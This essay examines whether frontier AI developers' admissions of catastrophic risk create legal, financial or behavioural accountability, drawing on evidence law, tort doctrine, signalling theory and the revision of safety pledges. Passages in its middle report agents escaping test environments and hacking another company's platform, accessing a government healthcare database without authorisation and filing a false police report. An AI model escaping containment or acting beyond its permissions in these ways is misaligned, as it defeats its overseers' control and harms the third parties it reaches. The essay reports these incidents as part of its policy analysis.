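# Do AI developers' public admissions of catastrophic risk create accountability?

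## What an admission is and how it could bind a company

Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, vast economic loss, or a lasting loss of human control, yet they continue to build it. An admission is a public statement by a company or its leaders that their own product or activity could cause serious harm. It creates accountability if it leads to a consequence such as a legal duty or payment, a cost in the market, or a change in conduct that outsiders can enforce.

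The statements go back more than a decade. Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX now owns an AI developer, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in 2015 that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded such remarks up to November 2025, and they vary by company. Anthropic's leaders raise extreme risks often. The heads of Google DeepMind do so in interviews, but the leaders of its parent, Google, do not. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the worry about extinction "complete B.S."

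The debate reached a much larger public in September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon accused the developers of "gambling with our lives" in a resignation post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. He put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligent system under human control. The company was then weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios compared the situation to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

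AI companies keep building despite the risks they admit because shareholders and rivals, both American and Chinese, push them to move fast, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AlgorithmWatch offers a less charitable explanation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, arguing that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. It adds that even the nuclear industry never tried this and always played down its dangers. The companies' motive may matter less in court than in public debate, since a plaintiff can quote a marketing line as easily as a sincere warning.

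### Four kinds of admission

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a San Francisco court. The groups want to block the companies' development of AI models, according to CBS News's *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). The opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) rely heavily on the defendants' own statements, which are of quite different kinds.

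Some admissions are general statements. Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote about making sure that humanity keeps control over superintelligence. In 2023, Altman and other chief executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence on extinction risk. Such statements don't specify a product, a date or how the harm would come about.

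A stated probability looks more exact than it usually is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could cover a great many outcomes. Hubinger's figure at least has an event and a deadline attached. Inside a lab, Axios observed, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. It is nothing like the failure rate of a jet engine, which engineers can count. (Geoffrey Hinton's widely quoted 10–20% is not an admission at all, because Hinton does not speak for a developer.)

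Outsiders can check a report of a specific incident because it concerns something that has already happened. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, got out of their test environments and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI found out days later. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs also list later cases from the news, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A news story counts as an admission only if the company publishes or confirms the facts.

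The last kind is a filing that the law requires. Two days before the nonprofits sued, Anthropic amended its prospectus, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public. The amended version said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Podcast interviews are voluntary, but a company selling shares must disclose what might harm its business, and investors can sue if the disclosure misleads them. Lawyers therefore have reason to list every danger they can think of, which makes it hard to treat a filing as a confession.

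### Four roles

An admission can do four different jobs once it is public.

- It can be evidence against the speaker: a landlord tells a neighbour that the stair rail is loose, and the tenant who later falls calls the neighbour as a witness.
- It can be a shield for the speaker: a hotel puts up a sign saying that its pool has no lifeguard, and points to the sign when a guest sues.
- It can be an enforceable promise: a roofer writes a five-year guarantee against leaks into the contract, and the homeowner sues on it when the ceiling drips.
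- It can be a signal that others act on: a mechanic mentions that she would not take a certain car on the motorway, and the buyer walks away.

The same statement may protect a company against one plaintiff and serve as evidence for another. The hotel's sign gives it some defense against a guest who read the sign and swam anyway, but none against the shop next door if the pool bursts. Anthropic's investors can read the prospectus and decide not to invest. A hospital whose records an AI agent breaks into never had that choice, so a warning to investors gives the company little protection against the hospital, whose lawyers can still quote it.

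### How a lawsuit uses a company's own words

Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. This ban does not apply to a company's own statements when its opponent offers them. In federal courts, the exemption comes from the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay*. It covers statements that the party made itself, adopted as true, or authorised someone to make, as well as what an employee says about matters within the job while still employed. The speaker need not testify. A party cannot use the rule to bring in its own statements, according to an evidence outline from Indiana University. A company can still show the jury its warning as a defence, because it usually wants to prove that it gave the warning, which is not a hearsay use.

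Many lawyers still call these statements "admissions", but the committee in charge of the federal rules dropped the word in 2011. *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents* records that it did so because a statement can qualify even if it "admitted" nothing and did the speaker no harm at the time. For example, a developer's cheerful remark about how powerful its model has become could qualify.

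The details of the rule matter for some of the best-known quotations. Hubinger was an Anthropic employee talking about Hubinger's own field of work, which is close to the textbook case. Coxon's accusation took in other developers too, and Coxon had already left OpenAI, so the employee provision would not help a plaintiff use it against OpenAI. Altman's essay calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence dates from February 2015, some months before OpenAI existed. A defence lawyer could fairly object that it was not the company's statement at all, unless OpenAI later adopted it. (State courts have their own evidence codes. California's, which would govern the nonprofits' suit, also lets in a party's own and authorised statements.)

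Even after a jury hears an admission, the company can explain it or argue the opposite. In Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission, OpenAI asked the judge to exclude the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an expert witness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, the motion described Russell's warnings about human extinction as "speculative" and "alarmist", although Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 statement. Russell did testify. An admission must also be relevant to the legal claim. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose, and even a sincere prediction of catastrophe proves very little about that.

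Public remarks also help plaintiffs find private ones. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath. Axios reported in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its records on the July break-in. Such a request usually comes before any demand to see the records.

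What the plaintiff has to prove depends on the type of liability. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. The harm must also be foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the company's position would have anticipated harm of that kind. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. Punitive damages are paid on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to punish and deter. Local News Matters notes that courts typically reserve them for egregious conduct.

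Admissions help plaintiffs most with foreseeability. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write a computer worm. The developer will say that the criminal caused the damage, and courts tend to accept that defence if the misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the defence is weaker when developers themselves acknowledge that serious misuse is possible. They also caution that foreseeability is a pliable concept and that some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse. A plaintiff who overcomes the defence must still show that the company took too little care, and an admission of danger does not show that.

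A different admission is useful for strict liability, because courts deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous consider the size of the risk and how far reasonable care can reduce it. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence is directly relevant to the second factor. But the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see the technology as socially useful, which leaves most plaintiffs with negligence claims.

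Proof that a company knew of a specific defect helps a negligence plaintiff much more than proof that it knew of a general danger, such as that cars can kill people. In the Ford Pinto litigation, the plaintiffs had Ford's internal cost-benefit analyses, which the California appeal court treated in 1981 as evidence that Ford knew of risks in the car's fuel system. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the case as precedent for using a manufacturer's risk assessments to show which hazards it knew about. Lawyers suing AI companies also focus on specific defects. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs in a suit over a ChatGPT user named Shamblin allege that OpenAI knew that ChatGPT's humanlike design hid its limitations and encouraged people to use it in place of human support. They rely on this design, which OpenAI could have changed, rather than on catastrophic risk.

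By this measure, Altman's and Musk's most famous lines are weak evidence, while a dry report about agents escaping a test environment is strong evidence, at least in a case about the next escape. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, written by a non-lawyer, similarly argues that American law is reluctant to act on speculation about what might kill people and tends instead to prevent deaths similar to those that have already happened. Extinction can't have happened before, and nobody would be left to sue afterwards.

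### Three tests

For any admission, we can ask whether it changed the company's legal exposure, its cost of capital or insurance, or its conduct.

Legal exposure is the easiest to observe, because courts publish their rulings. A judge may cite an admission when allowing a claim to proceed, or a company may settle soon after its internal documents come out. An admission can also reduce exposure, as when a company's warning to investors defeats an investor's suit.

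Share prices are also public, but they reflect many things at once. If a company describes a possible catastrophe and its valuation rises, investors may have ignored the warning, or they may have weighed it and expected the profits to be larger. Even investors who take a warning of extreme harm seriously can expect only limited losses from lawsuits, because a company can pay out no more than it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that damages beyond that sum give the company no further reason to take care. A shareholder who considers only lawsuits therefore has no more reason to want to prevent a disaster that kills a million people than one that just bankrupts the firm.

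Insurance could in principle do better, since an insurer can charge a careless developer higher premiums every year without waiting for a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether insuring frontier developers would have a regulatory effect on balance. In 2024 it was unclear from public information whether the developers had any liability insurance for catastrophic harms. If insurers decline to cover catastrophes, they have no premium to raise when a developer admits to catastrophic risk.

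A change in conduct is the hardest effect to show, because it means comparing what a company did after an admission with what it would have done had it kept quiet, which nobody can observe. Google DeepMind's leaders talk about extreme risks, and in 2025 the company twice updated its safety framework to cover more of them. The talk may have created pressure to act, or the same worried people may have been behind both, in which case the updates would have come anyway. Comparing talkative companies with quiet ones does not solve the problem, because managers who fear the technology are more likely both to say so and to spend money on safety. The only simple cases are those in which an admission did not restrain the speaker. Musk testified to "extreme concerns" about AI, and Gonzalez Rogers remarked that he was nonetheless "creating a company that is in the exact same space".

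Internal documents can narrow the gap. A memo in which managers delayed a release because their chief executive had just told the Senate that such models were dangerous would come close to proof. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers who fear liability may avoid investigating or documenting risks, in case the record later helps a plaintiff.

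## The 2023 statement on extinction risk and what a signature signals

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as "pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of others signed too, including Microsoft's chief technology officer, a sitting congressman, the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe, and two of the inventors of modern AI methods, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Future of Life Institute lists two co-founders of Musk's AI company, xAI, as signatories, but not Musk or anyone from Meta.

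The Center for AI Safety published the statement because experts found it hard to voice their worst fears about AI. It wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many people took those fears seriously. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of sounding like a crank could read the list of names and stop worrying about that. Signatures can create common knowledge even if the signers give up nothing by signing.

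The sentence does not identify who should mitigate the risk. Nobody who signed it agreed to slow down, spend money on safety, admit inspectors or compensate anyone, and a signatory could have started training a larger model the next morning without breaking their word. An open letter that Musk and others had signed that March called for a moratorium on more powerful systems, and AlgorithmWatch points out that none of the executives who signed it kept to it. Nobody could show that a signatory of the May sentence had failed in the same way, because it committed them to no specific action.

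### When a signal separates the careful from the careless

Economists worked out what makes a signal believable by thinking about job applicants. An employer can't see how productive an applicant is, and every applicant has reason to claim to be good. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that education can sort the applicants even if it does nothing for their productivity, provided that it costs the better workers less. (Cost here includes time and misery as well as money.)

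In Spence's example, a weak worker is worth 1 to the employer and a strong worker is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the weak worker 1 and the strong worker ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else. The weak worker gets no education if 1 > 2 − *y*, and the strong worker gets *y* units if 2 − *y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y* is between 1 and 2, so the employer can then infer productivity from education. If education cost both workers the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer could not use it to distinguish them.

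The public has a similar problem with AI developers, since it can't see which of them are careful. Suppose that a reputation for care is worth *B* to a firm, in customers, recruits and lenient regulators. An act separates careful firms from careless ones when

cost to a careful firm < *B* < cost to a careless firm.

Say that *B* is 10, and compare a binding delay, which the firm cannot cancel once it has announced it, with a signature.

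| Act | Value of the reputation | Cost to a careful firm | Cost to a careless firm | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding delay | 10 | 4 | 15 | Careful firm only |
| Signature | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Both |

The delay hurts the careful firm less because it would have spent much of that time on testing anyway. It gains 6 overall, while a careless firm that did the same would lose 5. Signing takes an afternoon at most and refusing would look bad, so both firms sign.

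Bayes' rule gives what an observer should conclude. Suppose the observer starts with even odds that a firm is careful. If both types of firm are certain to sign, then

P(careful | signed) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5,

which is where the observer started. After a binding delay the same sum gives (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

Not every company signed, so a signature may have carried a little information. If 90% of careful firms and 60% of careless ones would sign, an observer who starts with a 0.5 probability that a firm is careful would raise it to 0.6 after a signature and lower it to 0.2 after a refusal. But Meta's leaders had an obvious reason not to sign that was unrelated to care, since LeCun thought the risk was nonsense. A signature is probably better evidence of what the signer believes than of how the signer's company will behave.

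Competition can also make a signal stop working. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which applies signalling theory to AI companies, describes a collective action problem in which even well-meaning firms can't afford better practices. In the example, if rivals refuse to wait, a delay might cost the careful firm 12 instead of 4. The careful firm would then stop delaying, and an observer could no longer tell it from the careless one.

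### What cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk, a statement the speaker can make without giving anything up or committing to anything, can still be informative. A taxi driver believes the address a passenger gives because both want to end up in the same place. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what happens when interests only partly overlap. An informed sender talks to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies, and the talk is more informative when their interests are more closely aligned.

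A small example shows why the message has to be rough. Suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the company wants them 0.1 laxer. If the company reported exact figures, it would subtract 0.1, the regulator would add that back, the company would subtract more, and soon the figures would be meaningless. Two vague messages can still work. The company reports "low" when the danger is under 0.7 and "high" when it is over 0.7, and the regulator sets the rules at the midpoint of the reported range, 0.35 or 0.85. At a danger of exactly 0.7, the company would like rules of 0.6, which is equally far from both. Below 0.7 it prefers 0.35 and above 0.7 it prefers 0.85, so it gains nothing by lying.

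Once the company wants rules 0.25 laxer than the regulator does, the "low" range covers the whole scale and the regulator learns nothing, which game theorists call babbling. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when the two sides' interests coincide, but talk does no better than babbling when their interests are directly opposed.

AI executives' interests only partly match the public's. They would die in an extinction along with everyone else, but they also want to build quickly and make money. The 2023 statement suits a speaker in that position because it is a "high" message with no number. A person who puts the risk at 1% can sign it as comfortably as one who puts it at 80%.

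Reputation can keep people honest when they speak repeatedly, even if a false statement carries no direct penalty, as Spence noted in passing. It works less well for warnings about extinction. A weather forecaster who keeps predicting storms that never arrive loses viewers within weeks, but no one will be able to show in 2027 that a 10% estimate of extinction risk over the next decade was wrong.

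### Tying hands and paying up front

Governments face the same difficulty when they threaten each other. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a threat believable. The leader can tie hands, by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for dropping, so the penalty comes only if they back down. The leader can also sink costs, by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, which costs money whatever happens next.

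In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this theory to AI. It counted public commitments to test models as tying hands and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. It added instalment costs, which fall due over time, such as the cost of continuing to verify AI systems. It also added reducible costs, which a company pays at the start but can partly recoup, such as the cost of research into more interpretable models.

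A tied-hands signal works only if someone will punish the company for breaking its commitment. Suppose a company pledges not to release a dangerous model, faces a penalty of 30 for breaking the pledge, and has a 50% chance of getting caught. A careless company should expect to lose 15, which is more than the 10 it gains in reputation, so it will not make the pledge. If it can rewrite the pledge before breaking it, the expected loss drops to about zero and the pledge becomes cheap talk again. Later revisions of safety pledges therefore matter a great deal, although the 2023 statement contained no pledge to revise.

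Anthropic came closer to a sunk cost on 7 April 2026, when it published a 244-page report on a model that it did not intend to release to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, the company judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release and gave access only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable model, but it also gained publicity by announcing that it had built something too powerful to sell. Outsiders have no good way to subtract the value of that publicity from the lost revenue.

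The cost to Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September 2026, is easier to see. He left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Someone who thought the danger was invented would have been much more likely to wait. Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, which he also accused, so the warning could cost him money there too. This is good evidence of what Coxon believes, but weaker evidence of how Anthropic behaves. He said he feared the company would compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but had not seen it do so.

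### What leaders and employees have said since

Altman's warnings have softened. In 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us" and urged senators to license AI developers. In 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and he predicted in an essay that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". That November, OpenAI still called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and wrote that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them. Musk told senators in 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero", and two years later he expected that AI, not humans, would eventually be in charge.

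Some people give numerical estimates of the risk. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) collects several from researchers who had left the companies, and *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports Hubinger's.

| Speaker | Position when speaking | Chance | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | Future of Life Institute |
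| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment Science lead at Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years | Nolan |
| Paul Christiano | Had left OpenAI | 50% | "Doom" shortly after human-level AI | Alexander |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Had left OpenAI | About 80% | AI kills everyone | Alexander |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Had left Google | 10–50% | AI destroys humanity | Alexander |

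These figures should not be averaged, because they refer to different events. Hinton's range is 10–20% in some accounts and 10–50% in others, which suggests that people hold such figures loosely. The figures from Hinton, Christiano and Kokotajlo are also not admissions.

In September 2026, insiders at AI developers gave the warnings. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". Hubinger agreed in public, and then so did Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team. Marks wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" and that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, or make them pursue the goals people intend. The same week, Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He wrote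 that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.

Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, counted at least four similar warnings since 2023 from people more senior than Coxon, and thought the reach and the politics had changed. In response to Coxon's warning, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on AI's dangers for the following week. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had already signed a letter in July asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins. But OpenAI also told journalists that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public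 one.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Coxon insisted that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". A company's criticism of its own product is evidence of sincerity only if the criticism hurts the company on balance. People who take the warnings at face value often assume such harm when they add that no company would run down its own product unless it meant it. Suppose signing the 2023 statement harms a firm by 0.1 units but brings in publicity worth 3. The firm then gains 2.9 by signing, whether or not it believes the statement or anyone thinks better of its character.

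*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that warnings of extinction can help sell AI. Investors have put up enormous sums, and a technology that could end civilisation sounds powerful enough to justify them. Serazio, who studies media, does not accuse anyone of lying, because a sincere warning can also sell. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the theme in a commercial in July 2026. But Serazio looked at more than seventy AI commercials and found themes that included efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. Talk of extinction may impress investors and attract engineers who want to work on the problem, but it doesn't seem to be the usual way to sell chatbots.

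According to another theory, the companies want regulation because only a few rich firms could comply with it, which economists call regulatory capture. If so, a regulator should interpret their warnings differently. In the earlier example, the company wanted rules 0.1 laxer than the regulator did, so a "high" message meant that the danger was above 0.7 and justified rules of 0.85. If the company secretly wants rules 0.1 stricter, a "high" message means only that the danger is above 0.3, and it justifies rules of 0.65. A regulator who wrongly believes that the company wants laxer rules will therefore regulate too strictly.

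AlgorithmWatch uses the European Commission's record to support its theory that the warnings divert attention from present harm. Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement, praised the industry's "voluntary rules" moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The agenda clearly changed, but it is harder to show that the executives intended that change. AlgorithmWatch itself thinks a secret plan is less likely than executives noticing that the story worked.

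Alexander calls all three theories "clearly false". One of his replies is that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5%. These surveys don't show that the executives are sincere, but they make it much less likely that the executives invented the fear.

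Alexander's better reply is that Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. Spence used "signal" only for things that an applicant can change, and called fixed traits such as age "indices". A transcript from 2013 is an index in this sense because nobody can now change it to help a share offering. Altman's warnings from early 2015 also predate OpenAI. But an old record can't show why someone repeats the warning now, or stops. Altman's change of tone as OpenAI grew is equally consistent with him coming to think the danger was smaller and with him finding the subject less useful.

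The companies' lobbying fits poorly with the capture theory. A firm that wanted regulation to keep out rivals should welcome it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's first serious attempt at a binding safety law, in 2024. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post critical of Anthropic, accuses that company too of lobbying against strong regulation. If the accusation is right, it counts against both the capture theory and Anthropic's reputation for caution.

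The explanation that the warnings are hype has a similar problem. If talk of extinction were good for business, more executives would have taken it up. Microsoft and Nvidia both did extremely well, though Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared the technology to a microwave oven.

The companies also seem to have lost some goodwill over the warnings. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who are baffled that the public believed them, and Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, took Hubinger's post as more or less a threat. It is unclear how much damage the warnings did, because Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres. A loss of goodwill also doesn't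 prove that the companies were sincere, since companies often run advertising campaigns that backfire.

Some critics dispute the forecasts themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Security expert* reports a charge of "pure hype" against Anthropic and contrasts Amodei's prediction that AI could halve the number of entry-level office jobs with a study in which companies that invested in AI were hiring. Amodei made that prediction in 2025 with a five-year horizon, so it could still come true, and if it doesn't, that would show only that he was wrong.

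How executives act in private would be more useful evidence. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays a report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, power or water. This suggests that they take the risk seriously, since people don't usually prepare for a disaster they made up to sell software. But the scenario fell far short of extinction, and part of the plan was to shape the rules that politicians would turn to afterwards, which is close to what the capture theory predicts.

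The kind of regulation a company supports can also help show whether its warnings are sincere, if one considers whom the rules would burden. Amodei has called for developers to coordinate a slowdown, which fits both sincerity and self-interest, because a company near the front of the race gains from an agreement that holds everyone in place. An offer to accept limits that rivals could ignore would be much harder to explain as a business strategy. The best evidence for the hype theory would be a memo in which a marketing department tests extinction warnings on investors, but outsiders are unlikely to see one unless a court orders a company to hand it over.

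## Safety pledges, their revisions and the laws that now enforce them

In July 2023, two months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, seven companies promised the White House that they would take specific precautions. Unlike the statement, a pledge commits a company to act on the danger it admits, so outsiders can ask whether it did what it promised. For most of the period since then, they could do little if a company broke its pledge.

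### The White House and Seoul commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The eight commitments included attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The White House set no penalty for breaking them and assigned nobody to check compliance.

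The commitments were narrower than the announcement suggested. The July version covered only models more powerful than every model then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company that never surpassed GPT-4 had arguably committed to nothing. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared the promises with what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and gave a company a point for each one that its own documents supported. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

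The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), and Apple came last with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits its other results. Three companies met two of the three indicators and the remaining two can have met only one each, for a total of 8 out of 48 possible points, or about 17%.

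These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. A company with excellent security would score zero for security if it published nothing about it, and the companies had not promised to publish most of this information. The commitment to label AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. Meta got its point for protecting children because it partnered with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also can't show whether a company did anything because of the White House pledge, since OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models just as thoroughly without it.

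In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more specific promise to the British and South Korean governments. Each would publish a framework saying what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company set its own level and could change it later.

### How a framework works

Anthropic had published such a framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. The basic promise is that if tests show a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain safeguards in place before it continues.

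Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In the 2025 version, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The company then had to make the model hard to misuse and its weights hard for criminals to steal.

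OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability makes an existing route to such harm significantly more dangerous and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of route to such harm and needs safeguards even during development.

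A framework sets out a danger, a test for it and a required response. Its weakness is that the company writes, runs and grades the test itself. At both companies, senior executives make the decisions with advice from internal specialists.

### Anthropic and its rivals

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A footnote added that even if competitors' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to do so. Anthropic said it could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

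Anthropic kept an important part of its pledge. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for weapons-related content. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards. This is unusually direct evidence that a pledge changed a company's conduct, although it comes only from the company itself.

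Anthropic dropped or narrowed other parts before they fell due. It had promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, but it dropped that rule in March 2025 on the grounds that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

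Smaller lapses had a similar result. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of occasions on which it had not followed its policy exactly, which few companies would have done voluntarily. One round of tests, for example, had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk. The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed work.

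A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

A rewrite in February 2026 put this reasoning at the centre of the policy. In the July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the strictest safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry, and the company no longer commits to meeting them alone. For models that can automate AI research, it still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. Anthropic says it is preparing for a different situation,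 in which a close rival is careless. It would then "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. The US government had lost interest in safety rules. The research organisation RAND had said that the highest security standard under discussion, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

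This last argument is serious, but competition was no surprise to Anthropic, which had written a footnote about it in 2023. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treats the rewrite as a matter of trust, because the company abandoned an earlier commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. GovAI, an AI governance research group, concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

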